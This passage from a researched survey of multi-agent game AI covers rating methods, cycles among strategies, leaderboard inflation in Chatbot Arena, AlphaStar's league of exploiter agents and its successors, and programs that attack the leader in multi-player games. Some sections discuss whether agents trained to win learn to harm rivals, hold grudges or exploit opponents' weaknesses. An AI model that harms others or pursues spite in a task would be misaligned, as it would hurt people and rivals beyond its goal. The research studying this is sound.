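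When one agent beats all the others, the Nash equilibrium contains only that agent, and the rest are rated only on their results against it. Selecting agents by this rating rewards doing well against the strongest opponents and gives no credit for beating weak ones. An agent that loses to every opponent, but only narrowly to the champion, would outrank one that beats everyone except the champion and loses heavily to it.

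All the agents in the equilibrium mixture also tie, so a developer needs some other rule to choose among them. A tiny change in the results can move an agent from a tie for first place to a clear last, as in a three-agent example from Balduzzi and colleagues. Ratings under Nash averaging also still depend on the pool. Adding copies of an agent doesn't affect them, but adding an agent with a new style can change the mixture and every agent's rating.

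The same method can weight tasks instead of opponents. Balduzzi and colleagues applied it to 20 players, including a human baseline, on 54 Atari video games. They found that the human tied with the best programs of the time, and concluded that the usual average had favoured programs because the collection contained too many games that suited them. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) raises the opposite concern, that Nash averaging may judge agents on only a few tasks even when data on many are available. Nash averaging also doesn't let developers give important tasks more weight.

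### Separating strength from cycles

Balduzzi and colleagues also showed how to split a table of log-odds $A$ into a transitive part, which a single rating per agent can explain, and a cyclic part, which it can't:

$$A_{ij} = (r_i - r_j) + C_{ij}, \qquad r_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_k A_{ik}.$$

Here $r_i$ is agent $i$'s average log-odds over all $n$ agents. In the example with two rocks, paper's average is 1.15 and scissors' is -1.15, so the transitive part puts paper ahead of scissors by 2.3. The actual log-odds are -4.6, so the cyclic part is -6.9. Ratings can predict every result correctly only if the cyclic part is zero for every pair. The split depends on the pool. With only one rock, every average is zero and the whole table is cyclic.

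Cycles also appear among real programs. Balduzzi and colleagues compared two reduced versions of AlphaGo, one using only its value network and the other only its policy network, with Zen, an older Go program.

| Result | Actual | Elo's prediction | Prediction with a cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value version beats policy version | 70% | 41% | 72% |
| Policy version beats Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
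| Zen beats value version | 60% | 42% | 55% |

Elo picks the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings. The last column comes from multidimensional Elo, which gives each agent a few extra numbers to describe its place in cycles. This improves the predictions, but *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* notes that someone can still manipulate the ratings by adding copies of an agent.

### Alpha-rank

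Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2019), in *α-Rank*, rate agents by how long each would last in a simulated process of evolution. At first, all $m$ members of a population use the same agent. One member switches to another agent, and members then tend to copy whoever gets better results. The newcomer takes over the whole population with probability

$$\rho = \frac{1 - e^{-\alpha d}}{1 - e^{-m\alpha d}},$$

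where $d$ is the newcomer's result minus the incumbent's. If they do equally well, the probability is $1/m$. The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of selection. When it is large, a better newcomer almost always takes over and a worse one almost never does. An agent's score is the share of time the population spends using it as newcomers keep arriving.

In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, each agent scores one-third. Adding a second copy of rock makes the scores unequal, at least when one population supplies both players. With strong selection, paper scores 40 per cent and the other three agents score 20 per cent each. Either copy of rock can displace scissors, but only scissors can displace paper, so paper lasts twice as long as scissors each time it takes over.

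Selecting on this score would favour agents that few others can displace, regardless of how many weak opponents they beat. Omidshafiei and colleagues tested it on 56 versions of AlphaZero saved during chess training. The last version came first with a score of 0.39, but one saved 86.4 per cent of the way through training came fifth, ahead of several later ones. Among ten agents for a simulated football game, they found many cycles, and six agents survived in the long run. Among seven variants of AlphaGo, the full program got the entire score.

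### How common are cycles?

Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, propose that cycles are concentrated at middling levels of play. They picture a game's strategies as a spinning top, with strength as its height and the variety of strategies that beat one another in cycles as its width. The top is narrow at both ends because there are few ways to play almost perfectly or to lose to everyone, and wide in the middle because there are very many ways to be mediocre. If cycles were equally common at every level, ratings would be a poor guide to strength even among the best agents.

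They proved that the middle can be extremely wide. In Go, for example, two players can use their early moves as a code to identify themselves, then win or lose according to a list agreed in advance. Any pattern of results is possible this way, including a cycle of at least $2^{1000}$ strategies. No sensible player would use such strategies, so we can infer little from the proof about the cycles an agent is likely to meet in training.

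"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" reports experiments on several games, including tic-tac-toe and Connect Four. For each game, the researchers created about 1,000 agents by varying the depth and random choices of search programs, and included some that tried to lose. They then grouped the agents by finding the equilibrium mixture, removing every agent in it and repeating this with the rest. The groups were largest at medium strength and smaller towards the weakest and strongest agents, as the paper's spinning-top model predicts. A collection of AlphaStar's StarCraft agents also fitted the pattern, although those came from training rather than from the same sampling method.

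Czarnecki and colleagues also simulated selection, starting with the weakest agents and repeatedly replacing the oldest member of a population with the weakest available agent that beat the population on average. Small populations cycled, but those above a certain size, which differed between games, reached the strongest agents in almost every experiment.

Some games invented for research don't follow this pattern. In Blotto, where players divide troops among battlefields, the groups kept growing as play improved. In a purely cyclic game, no population was large enough to stop the cycling. The evidence therefore supports trusting ratings more near the top only in games that people play for fun. It also comes from samples of strategies, because even tic-tac-toe has more than $10^{567}$ distinct ones.

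### Language models ranked by votes

Language models compete in a public contest called Chatbot Arena. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes how a visitor writes a prompt and gets answers from two unnamed models. The visitor votes for one answer, for a tie or for "both are bad", and only afterwards sees the models' names. The platform chooses which models meet, and changes how often each appears as models join and leave. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), the organisers' account, announced the release of 100,000 votes for research.

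The site first used Elo and later moved to the Bradley-Terry model, which uses the same kind of win probability but fits all the votes together, so their order doesn't matter. A model's score reflects how often voters prefer its answers to those of other models, not how often the answers are correct. It also depends on who votes and what they ask.

*Personalized Benchmarking* (2026) criticises rankings like this for assuming that all users have the same preferences. Suppose one-third of voters rank three models in the order X, Y, Z, another third in the order Y, Z, X, and the rest in the order Z, X, Y. Then X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, each with two-thirds of the vote. All three models get the same score, even though every voter has a favourite.

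Developers can also use the Arena to choose which version of a model to release. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined two million contests involving 243 models and found that a few companies could test many versions privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4.

Choosing the highest of several measured scores inflates the result even if the versions are equally good. If 27 identical versions were each scored with a standard error of 10 points, the highest score would be about 20 points too high on average. Singh and colleagues tested this on a small scale by submitting the same model twice. It scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. The margins of error overlapped, as expected. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

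Private testing also gives a company more of the visitors' prompts. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, together received less than a third. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70 per cent, its win rate on an automated test similar to Arena rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, but the model gained little on other tasks.

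The pool of models also changed. The Arena had officially retired 47 models, but Singh and colleagues found that 205 had almost stopped appearing. Bradley-Terry scores are reliable only if enough contests connect the models, directly or through other models, and removing models weakens those connections.

The paper's contributors acknowledge that several of them worked at Cohere, which had its own models in the Arena. The organisers disputed the findings, arguing that a company isn't treated unfairly just because another chooses to submit more models. Equal access would make the contest fairer, but publishing only the best of many scores would still inflate the results. Singh and colleagues therefore recommended publishing every score and limiting the number of versions tested privately.

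### Ratings that ignore copies

Marris, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Deviation Ratings* that visitors can also inflate a model's Arena score by submitting many similar prompts that suit it. They suggest treating the contest as a three-player game in which two players choose models and the third chooses prompts that separate them. Nash averaging works only for two-player zero-sum games, so they devised a rating for games with any number of players and any payoffs.

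The method looks for a joint distribution $\sigma^*$ over everyone's choices from which no player would gain, on average, by committing in advance to a single choice. Game theorists call this a coarse correlated equilibrium. The rating of choice $a'_p$ for player $p$ is the average change in that player's payoff $G_p$ from committing to it:

$$r_p(a'_p) = \sum_a \sigma^*(a)\,\bigl[G_p(a'_p, a_{-p}) - G_p(a)\bigr].$$

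Here $a$ is a full set of choices and $a_{-p}$ is what the other players choose. The rating is never above zero. Many distributions may qualify, so the algorithm makes the largest of these changes as small as possible, fixes the ratings that determine it, and repeats this for the rest. A copy only repeats a condition the algorithm has already taken into account, so it changes no rating.

Marris and colleagues tried this on LiveBench, a set of 18 tasks, because the Arena doesn't compare every model on every prompt. In the August 2024 data, four models tied for first: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o. Each was good at different tasks.

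They also used ratings to select policies. Starting with eight random policies for each player, they repeatedly replaced the lowest-rated quarter with new random policies. Both deviation ratings and simple averages brought the population closer to equilibrium in a zero-sum game, but only deviation ratings did so in a general-sum game. Average payoffs fell by about the same amount under both, so selecting by deviation ratings didn't make the players better off.

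### Ratings and harmful choices

A rating that ignores copies can still reward harm. In the earlier example, an agent chooses between action A, which gives it and its rival 3 points each, and action B, which gives it 2 and its rival none. If both players now make this choice, each adds up the points it gets from both choices.

| Agent | Points against an A-player | Points against a B-player |
|---|---|---|
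| Always plays A | 6 | 3 |
| Always plays B | 5 | 2 |

Against any opponent, playing A earns one point more than playing B. But when an A-player meets a B-player, the B-player wins by 5 points to 3. Elo and TrueSkill count only the win, not the points, so they rate the B-player higher. Nash averaging based on win rates does too, because the B-player beats the only other agent in the pool.

Deviation ratings based on points give A a rating of 0 and B a rating of -1, because they measure what each choice earns the player who makes it. Alpha-rank's result depends on which agents compete for survival. If both players come from one population, it compares the B-player's 5 points with the A-player's 3, and B takes over. If each side has its own population, it compares agents that face the same opponent, and A takes over. This matches Schaffer's result that harming a rival helps most when the rival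 is competing for the same place.

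## AlphaStar's league and its exploiter agents, 2019 to 2023

Cycles among strategies make ratings unreliable and training harder, because an agent can keep beating its latest opponent while forgetting how to beat older ones. DeepMind faced this problem in StarCraft II, a video game in which no single strategy beats all the others. It trained AlphaStar in a league, a growing pool of current agents and frozen earlier agents that serve as one another's opponents. Some agents in the league, called exploiter agents, trained to find weaknesses in other agents rather than to be strong in general.

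In StarCraft II, two players each control one of three races (Terran, Protoss or Zerg). They gather resources, build bases and armies, and try to destroy all the opponent's buildings. A player sees enemy units only near its own, so it has to send out scouts. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) estimates that a player has about $10^{26}$ possible choices at each step. A game lasts about ten minutes and takes thousands of actions.

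An agent acting at random would almost never find a working strategy in such a game, so DeepMind first trained AlphaStar to imitate human play. The training data was 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22 per cent. The resulting network played better than 84 per cent of ranked humans. DeepMind then improved it by reinforcement learning, with a reward of +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and -1 for a loss.

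### Why self-play goes in circles

An agent that always learns to build whatever beats its previous version can end up building the units it started with. *AlphaStar* (2019), DeepMind's announcement of the final version, illustrates this by comparing three kinds of StarCraft unit to rock, paper and scissors.

Practice makes the problem worse. An agent that has mostly used ground units will lose at first if it builds flying ones, because it doesn't yet know how to control them. It therefore builds fewer of them, gets less practice, and may abandon a strategy that would have worked.

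In fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951, each new version is a best response to an even mixture of all earlier versions instead of only the latest one. In rock-paper-scissors, a player that starts with rock switches to paper, then to scissors only when paper makes up more than two-thirds of its history. The player keeps cycling through the three moves in longer and longer runs, but each move's share of its history approaches one-third.

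In any two-player zero-sum game, this mixture of past versions approaches a Nash equilibrium. The latest version may still be easy to beat, like a rock-paper-scissors player who is in the middle of a long run of paper.

Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which Marc Lanctot and colleagues introduced in 2017, give past versions unequal weights:

1. Play all the agents in a pool against one another and record the results.
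2. Choose a mixture of the pool, such as the equilibrium mixture that Nash averaging uses for ratings.
3. Train a new agent as a best response to that mixture. The "oracle" in the name is whatever procedure supplies this response.
4. Add the new agent to the pool and repeat.

If the pool starts with only rock, this method first adds paper. Paper beats rock, so it gets all the weight in the next mixture, and the method then adds scissors, the best response to paper. Once the pool contains all three, each gets a weight of one-third, and no new agent can beat the mixture on average. In StarCraft, however, training finds only an approximate best response and may miss a good one that depends on units the agent has never learned to use.

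### Choosing the opponents that still win

DeepMind found that even fictitious self-play, which applies fictitious play to learning agents, did not produce strong StarCraft players. An improving agent soon beats most of its past versions in nearly every game, and learns little from doing so. Prioritized fictitious self-play (PFSP) therefore chooses opponents according to how well the agent does against them. If the agent's win rate against past player $i$ is $x_i$, the chance that it plays $i$ next is

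$$\frac{f(x_i)}{\sum_j f(x_j)},$$

where the sum covers every past player it could meet. AlphaStar used two versions of the weighting function $f$:

$$f_{\text{hard}}(x) = (1-x)^p, \qquad f_{\text{var}}(x) = x(1-x).$$

The first favours the opponents that beat the agent most often, and a larger $p$ makes the preference stronger. The second favours opponents of similar strength. Suppose an agent has win rates of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 against three past players, and $p$ is 2. Its games divide as follows:

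| Win rate against the past player | Even mixture | $(1-x)^2$ | $x(1-x)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 33% | 1% | 21% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 23% | 58% |
| 0.1 | 33% | 76% | 21% |

The first weighting, $f_{\text{hard}}$, makes training improve an agent's worst result more than its average. This matters in a game where a rare strategy can defeat an otherwise strong player. Suppose an agent always beats 99 past players and always loses to one. Its average win rate is 99 per cent, and with an even mixture it would spend only 1 per cent of its games on the opponent it can't beat. Under $f_{\text{hard}}$ it would spend all of them on that opponent.

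DeepMind used $f_{\text{var}}$ for main exploiters and for struggling main agents, because a weak agent learns little from an opponent that always beats it.

### Three kinds of agent

The league trained twelve agents at once, with one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters for each of the three races. Main agents had to cope with every opponent and were the ones DeepMind later tested against people. The system periodically froze a copy of an agent and added it to the league as a new player. It also reset some exploiters to the network that had learned by imitating humans.

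| Agent | Opponents | When a copy joins the league | Reset after adding a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | 35% current main agents; 50% all past players; 15% past main agents it can no longer beat and past main exploiters | Every 2 billion steps | Never |
| Main exploiter | Current main agents, with practice against their earlier copies if it rarely wins | After beating all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | Always |
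| League exploiter | All past players | After beating every player in the league in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps | 25% of the time |

A main exploiter had 2 billion steps, or roughly 11 hours at about 50,000 steps a second, to find a way of beating the main agents before it had to start again from the imitation network. League exploiters looked for strategies that no player in the league could handle. Main exploiters did not train against league exploiters, so a league exploiter could keep a strategy that was easy to counter.

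Exploiters got the same reward for a win or loss as main agents, with no bonus for finding a weakness or damaging a particular rival. Their opponents made them specialists, because an agent that plays only three others can ignore any strategy those three never use.

Main agents had an additional reward in some games for following the order in which a human player had constructed buildings and units. Training also penalized all the agents when their choices differed too much from those of the imitation network. Both measures helped preserve a variety of strategies, and neither depended on which opponent the agent faced.

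The league also differed from the population in Capture the Flag, where weak agents copied strong ones. An exploiter that failed to reach a 70 per cent win rate still joined the league when its time ran out, and it stayed there however often it later lost. Win rates affected how often other agents played against it, so main agents played many games against an exploiter that could beat them and almost none against one they always beat.

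### What the exploiters added

Vinyals and colleagues tested smaller leagues on one map, with both players using Protoss. They measured the main agents' Elo ratings against a fixed set of test agents. They also measured relative population performance, the expected result between two leagues when each uses its best mixture of agents against the other.

| League | Main agents' Elo | Relative population performance |
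|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
| With main and league exploiters | 1,824 | 62% |

With exploiters added, the main agents became stronger and the league as a whole became much harder to exploit. But the exploiters also increased the number of agents, so some of the improvement could have come from a larger variety of opponents, whether or not those opponents had trained to beat particular agents.

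A second experiment used only main agents and varied their choice of opponents. To measure forgetting, Vinyals and colleagues took an agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions and averaged this over training.

| Opponents | Elo | Lowest win rate against past versions |
|---|---|---|
| Current version | 1,519 | 46% |
| All past versions equally | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions chosen by PFSP | 1,273 | 70% |
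| Half current version, half PFSP | 1,540 | 71% |

Plain self-play came within 21 Elo points of the best method, but its agents lost more often than they won against some earlier version of themselves. Elo alone would not have revealed this. Training only against past versions prevented much of this forgetting but made learning slow. Mixing the two methods avoided both problems.

Human data made a larger difference than the exploiters. Without human data, the agent's Elo was 149, compared with 1,540 when the same training included imitation, the penalty and the human build orders. The exploiters started with a repertoire of human strategies, so they didn't have to invent their attacks from nothing.

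The exploiters' strategies were much more specialized than those of the main agents. Vinyals and colleagues counted cycles of three players in which each beat the next in at least 70 per cent of games. They found about 3 million cycles that included an exploiter, but only about 200 among main agents alone. Exploiters made up most of the league's nearly 900 players, but that explains only a small part of the gap. By rough arithmetic, about one in 40 groups of three containing an exploiter formed a cycle, compared with fewer than one in 10,000 groups of main agents.

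Later main agents, by contrast, consistently beat earlier ones. The league's equilibrium mixture also gave most of its weight to recent players. One player entered the mixture on day 20 and dropped out five days later because newer agents beat it.

### Strategies outside the league

All this evidence comes from players inside the league or closely related to it. As a further check, Vinyals and colleagues trained 17 test agents without exploiters, each on a chosen human strategy. One was the cannon rush, in which a player attacks early by building gun towers near the enemy's base. The main agents beat a growing share of the 17 as training went on.

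DeepMind then had AlphaStar play on Battle.net, the game's online server, under anonymous accounts. The three final agents played 30 games each and won 61 of the 90.

| Race | Rating | Games won |
|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 6,275 | 25 of 30 |
| Terran | 6,048 | 18 of 30 |
| Zerg | 5,835 | 18 of 30 |

These ratings placed AlphaStar above 99.8 per cent of about 90,000 ranked players on the European server. It reached Grandmaster level, the highest league, with all three races. It played through a movable camera view, as humans do, and could take at most 22 actions in five seconds.

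The anonymous games measured how AlphaStar did against people who had no chance to study it. DeepMind stopped an earlier round of tests when players began to identify the program, and later spread the games over several accounts. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that they did not directly measure how well AlphaStar would resist repeated attempts to exploit it.

In the published games, Grandmaster players easily beat AlphaStar with cannon rushes, even though this was one of the 17 test strategies. A test agent that has learned the cannon rush may do it less well than a human expert, or differently, in which case beating the test agent is weak evidence that AlphaStar can beat the expert.

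### TStarBot-X: a league on a smaller budget

Han, Xiong and colleagues (2020), working at the Chinese company Tencent, tried to reproduce AlphaStar's league in *TStarBot-X*. They used 288 graphics processors, while AlphaStar used 3,072 cores of a different type of processor. Their league processed training data about 50 times more slowly than AlphaStar's. To make the task easier, they trained only for games between Zerg players on one map.

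A league that copied AlphaStar's mix of agents settled on the same few units within five days. Each reset returned an exploiter to the human-imitation stage, while the main agent kept improving. Giving exploiters as many training steps as AlphaStar's had would have taken more than ten days per attempt, and with fewer steps they were too weak to catch up.

Han and colleagues responded by changing where the exploiters started:

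- A specific exploiter began with one of six networks, each trained on human games that featured a particular unit or strategy.
- An evolutionary exploiter restarted from whichever past evolutionary exploiter had the best win rate against the main agent.
- An adaptive evolutionary exploiter restarted from a past one that won between 20 and 50 per cent of its games against the main agent, preferring one close to 50 per cent.

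The second rule selected agents by how often they beat one named rival. It tended to produce several strong exploiters with similar strategies, and when these joined the league in quick succession, they disrupted the main agent's training. The adaptive rule produced somewhat weaker but more varied exploiters, which gave the main agent a steadier supply of opponents it could learn to beat.

Han and colleagues dropped league exploiters. They suspected that AlphaStar's main agents would have gained about as much from the same number of extra games against their own past versions, but they did not test this at AlphaStar's scale.

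With the new exploiters, agents in the league used many more kinds of units and buildings. After 33 days the league had 117 agents, and the main agent beat most of them. It also won nine of ten games against two human players ranked Master, one rank below Grandmaster, although neither specialized in Zerg. The exploiters were not the only cause of these results, because Han and colleagues had also added hand-written rules to help the agent discover important responses.

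The main agent sometimes adapted too much to a single opponent. For a while, it built defences against air attack whenever its opponent walled off its base, before it had seen any flying units or the buildings that produce them. One strong exploiter in the league was opening with a wall and then an early air attack. Those defences made sense against this exploiter but would waste resources against an opponent who had built the wall for another reason.

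### Giving exploiters a strategy to follow

AlphaStar's main exploiters became less successful as training went on. Vinyals and colleagues took this as a sign that the main agents were growing more robust. It could also mean that the exploiters were failing to find remaining weaknesses.

In 2023, Huang, Wu and colleagues reported evidence for the second explanation in *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*. They trained a smaller copy of AlphaStar, whose exploiters also did worse over time, and compared it with their own program, ROA-Star. Most of ROA-Star's exploiters each followed one of 193 strategies from human games until their next reset, rather than searching freely for a winning strategy. They earned points for following that strategy as well as for winning.

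Half of the resets produced explorative exploiters, which practised strategies that the main agent carried out badly. They started from the imitation network and looked for weaknesses in the main agent's overall plan. Another 30 per cent produced exploitative exploiters, which started as copies of the main agent, took up one of its most successful strategies and concentrated on controlling individual units better than it did. The remaining 20 per cent produced exploiters of AlphaStar's original kind.

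ROA-Star also learned to predict the opponent's hidden units and buildings, and it received a reward when scouting improved the prediction. Huang and colleagues trained versions with different combinations of these changes for five days, then found each version's lowest win rate against the others.

| Version | Lowest win rate |
|---|---|
| Copy of AlphaStar | 6% |
| Exploiters following random strategies | 12% |
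| Opponent prediction and scouting | 19% |
| Explorative and exploitative exploiters | 21% |
| ROA-Star, with both changes | 50% |

Random strategies helped less than chosen ones. Better scouting helped nearly as much as better exploiters. A main agent may lose to an unusual attack because it has never faced one or because it doesn't notice the attack in time, and adding exploiters directly addresses only the first cause.

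After ten days, ROA-Star's main agent won 44 per cent of games against its hardest opponent from either league, while the copy of AlphaStar won 1 per cent against its hardest. The copy had much less training than DeepMind's original, so the 1 per cent figure does not apply to the original. But the result shows that a main agent can remain very vulnerable even as its own exploiters get worse at beating it.

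Huang and colleagues also tested ROA-Star against professionals who played it repeatedly, which AlphaStar's anonymous games had not tested. After 50 days of training, ROA-Star played 20 games against each of three professionals, who could study recordings during the breaks. It won 12 games against one and 10 against each of the others.

ROA-Star led all three players at first, but its win rate fell as they learned more about it. Huang and colleagues conclude that nobody found a strategy that could beat it continually. But two of the players finished level with it, so it must have lost more games than it won against them after its early lead. Twenty games were too few to tell whether its win rate would have kept falling.

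### A rival that learns from losing

A main exploiter was rewarded for beating one small group of agents, which makes it the clearest case in AlphaStar of training against particular rivals. This training produced narrow strategies, as the millions of cycles indicate. A main exploiter faced only main agents and their earlier copies, so it could succeed by playing the same attack in every game, without recognizing its opponent or having any lasting attitude towards it.

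Two-player StarCraft is zero-sum, so an exploiter's play can't show whether it had learned to harm the main agent as a goal separate from winning. DeepMind reports no test in a game where harming the main agent would also have left the exploiter worse off.

AlphaStar's main agents always kept their places in the league, even when an exploiter beat them, whereas in Pollack and Blair's backgammon experiment a successful challenger replaced the champion. After a loss, a main agent played more games against the opponent that had beaten it. An exploiter's success therefore helped the main agent improve, while the exploiter itself was reset to the imitation network.

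DeepMind compares exploiters to friends who help a StarCraft player by exposing flaws in their game. The comparison fits the exploiters' effect on the league, but they were rewarded for winning, not for helping. If developers stop training the main agent and keep training an exploiter against it, the same reward produces an attacker whose target can no longer adapt.

DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), an earlier announcement with the same main title, describes a league in which each agent had its own goal. One agent might have to beat a single competitor, while another had to beat many competitors and build more of a certain unit. In December 2018, agents from this league beat two professional players 5-0 each, although the agents could see the whole visible map without moving a camera.

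Early in the league's training, risky rushes did well, but this most aggressive opening lost its advantage once other agents had learned to defend against it. Agents later abandoned rushes for other strategies, such as training extra workers or sacrificing two flying units called Oracles to disrupt the opponent's economy. Like OpenAI Five's habit of giving up its own safest lane, this sacrifice makes sense for an agent trained to win, though it can look like spite.

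### Later leagues

Researchers have since used leagues in smaller games and for other purposes. *Strategy Masking* (2025) describes one for Coup, a bluffing card game. After every 50,000 games, the system saves a copy of the main learner and trains an exploiter for another 50,000 games, then adds the exploiter to the league.

*Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a league for racing. The learner races its own past versions 75 per cent of the time and opponents from a fixed pool of 20 the rest of the time. Four of the 20 had learned only to finish laps quickly, ignoring other racers. The other 16 came from agents that had trained together. The league exposed the learner to racers with different habits because agents that trained together learned to coordinate in ways that did not carry over to unfamiliar opponents.

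*AlphaExploitem* (2026) trains a poker agent to win as much as possible from weak opponents by adding deliberately flawed players to the league. AlphaStar's main weighting, by contrast, gave almost no games to opponents the agent already beat. The poker agent also plays its own past versions, whose mistakes differ from those the designers thought of.

League training doesn't guarantee that an agent will be hard to beat. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that league training and PSRO made policies more robust, but that a newly trained exploiter could still win more than half of its games against policies from every method tested.

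McDonald, Tsang and Kerr (2026), in *FootsiesGym*, found a similar gap between winning and robustness in a simple fighting game. Agents that chose past opponents by PFSP had positive average results against agents from all three other training methods, but were not significantly harder to exploit than agents trained with either of two versions of a standard learning algorithm. McDonald and colleagues tuned all the methods only roughly, so better tuning might change these results.

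In another test, the agents faced an opponent that never moved or attacked. A win was worth 10 points and running out of time was worth nothing, so the agents had a strong incentive to attack. As training went on, however, they increasingly waited for the opponent to act and became less likely to attack one that stood still. They had probably learned that attacking first is risky against a skilled opponent, and kept waiting even when there was no risk. If training to win had given them a general desire to hurt opponents, they should have attacked this defenceless one more readily.

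## More than two players: ganging up, attacking the leader and kingmaking, 2009 to 2026

Nearly every contest described so far had two sides, even when each side had several players. In a free-for-all, which has three or more players and no fixed teams, two players can gang up on a third, and harming one rival may help another.

By the minimax theorem, each player in a two-player zero-sum game has a strategy that guarantees a certain average payoff whatever the opponent does. A Go program can therefore aim to be hard to beat without knowing whom it will face. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2020) point out in *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games* that the theorem has no general counterpart for three or more players.

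Their game Odd One Out shows how two players can gang up on a third. Three players each choose one of two actions, and a player wins outright by choosing differently from the other two. If all three choose the same action, they share the win. When everyone chooses at random, each player gets one-third of a win on average. But if two players agree always to choose different actions, the third always matches one of them and the other wins, so no strategy guarantees the third player any share of the wins.

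### A last move that decides who wins

Kingmaking happens when a player who cannot win decides which of the others does. Suppose three players have 10, 7 and 6 points, and the player with 6 has the final move. That player can gain 3 points, which lets the leader win, or cut the leader's score by 5, which makes the player with 7 the winner.

| | Gain 3 | Take 5 from the leader |
|---|---|---|
| Final scores | 10, 7 and 9 | 5, 7 and 6 |
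| Winner | The leader | The middle player |
| Last player's place | Second | Second |
| Last player's score | 9 | 6 |
| Its score minus the best rival's | -1 | -1 |
| Its score minus the others' average | 0.5 | 0 |

An agent rewarded only for winning has no reason to prefer either move, since it loses both ways. The same is true of an agent rewarded for its final place or its margin to the best rival. An agent rewarded for its own score, or for its score minus the others' average, prefers to gain 3 points. Subtracting the others' average resembles OpenAI's reward subtraction in Dota 2.

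These preferences depend on the exact numbers. If the last player could gain only 2 points, its margin to the best rival would be -2 instead of -1, and its score minus the others' average would be -0.5 instead of 0. An agent rewarded on either measure would then prefer to take points from the leader, and only the agent rewarded for its own score would still choose to gain points.

When an agent is rewarded only for winning, training doesn't teach it what to do on this last move, so its choice depends on what it has learned in other positions. Earlier in a game, holding back the leader can turn a likely loss into a win. An agent that has learned to do this might keep doing it at the end, when it no longer helps.

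A third player also makes some kinds of hostility visible, but not all. Suppose the payoffs $a$, $b$ and $c$ always add up to zero, and the agent receiving $a$ gives both rivals' payoffs the weight $w$. It values an outcome at

$$a + w(b + c) = (1-w)a.$$

As in a two-player game, an agent that is equally hostile to all its rivals therefore ranks the outcomes in the same order as a selfish one. But an agent with a grudge against one rival, which values an outcome at $a + wb$ with $w$ below zero, will sometimes give up payoff to harm that rival, which benefits the third player. In the example above, where neither move wins, even a slight grudge against the leader would decide which move the agent makes.

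### Programs that attack the leader

Some programs attack the leader because their programmers designed them to. A program that searches ahead needs an assumption about how the other players will reply. *An Overview of Search Techniques* traces two common assumptions to the algorithms maxn (1986) and paranoid search (2000). Maxn assumes that every player maximizes its own score. Paranoid search assumes that all the other players work together against the program. That assumption is often wrong, so a paranoid program tends to play too defensively.

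*Mixing Search Strategies for Multi-Player Games* (Zuckerman, Felner and Kraus, 2009) added an offensive search. Like maxn, it assumes that the other players maximize their own scores, but it picks the move that leaves a chosen target worst off.

Suppose a program can expand, fortify or raid, and a rival then chooses one of two replies. Each entry gives the resulting scores of the program, the rival and the leader, in that order.

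| Move | Reply that is best for the rival | The rival's other reply |
|---|---|---|
| Expand | 5, 4, 6 | 1, 3, 7 |
| Fortify | 4, 5, 6 | 3, 2, 7 |
| Raid | 3, 6, 2 | 2, 4, 5 |

Maxn predicts the replies in the middle column and expands, for a score of 5. Paranoid search assumes the replies that are worst for the program, which would leave it with 1, 3 or 2 points depending on its move, so it fortifies for the 3. Offensive search predicts the same replies as maxn, but it raids because that leaves the leader with only 2 points. Raiding gives the program 2 points fewer than expanding and puts the rival in first place.

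Zuckerman and colleagues combined the three searches in an algorithm called MP-Mix. Before each move, it follows this rule:

1. Estimate every player's score and subtract the second-highest from the highest.
2. If the program leads by at least a defensive threshold $T_d$, use paranoid search.
3. If another player leads by at least an offensive threshold $T_o$, use offensive search against that player.
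4. Otherwise, use maxn.

The rule was designed for games in which only the winner gets anything, so second place is worth no more than last. It can then make sense for a losing player to weaken itself if this stops the leader.

Under the rule, a player does not attack when the top two players are close together, however far ahead of the rest they are. Zuckerman and colleagues expected the two leaders to weaken each other while the others caught up.

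They tested MP-Mix in Hearts, a four-player card game in which players try to avoid penalty points. A tournament ends when someone reaches 100 points, and the player with the fewest points wins. Each program in the table played against three maxn programs, so a program as good as maxn should win about a quarter of the time.

| Program | Tournaments won |
|---|---|
| MP-Mix with both thresholds | 32% |
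| MP-Mix with defence only | 28% |
| Maxn | 23% |
| Paranoid search | 20% |
| MP-Mix with attack only | 16% |

The version that could attack but not defend did worst. Zuckerman and colleagues explain that it weakened itself along with the leader, while the other two players got closer to winning. The version that could do both had a win rate of 32 per cent, compared with 28 per cent for the one that could only defend, but each version played only 500 tournaments, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

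MP-Mix did better in Risk, a board game about conquering territory. In games with two players of each type, the MP-Mix programs together won 43 per cent, compared with 30 per cent for paranoid search and 27 per cent for maxn. Attacking was switched off in this experiment, so the gain came from choosing when to defend. With both thresholds on, and against a different set of programs, MP-Mix won 27 per cent of six-player games, compared with 20 per cent for the next best program.

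Games also differ in how easily one player can harm another. Zuckerman and colleagues estimated the share of positions in which a player's choice of move affected a given opponent's score. It was more than 80 per cent in Risk and no more than 40 per cent in Hearts. They suggest that MP-Mix helps most where this share is high. In Bingo the share would be zero, so an agent trained to win at it could never learn to attack the leader.

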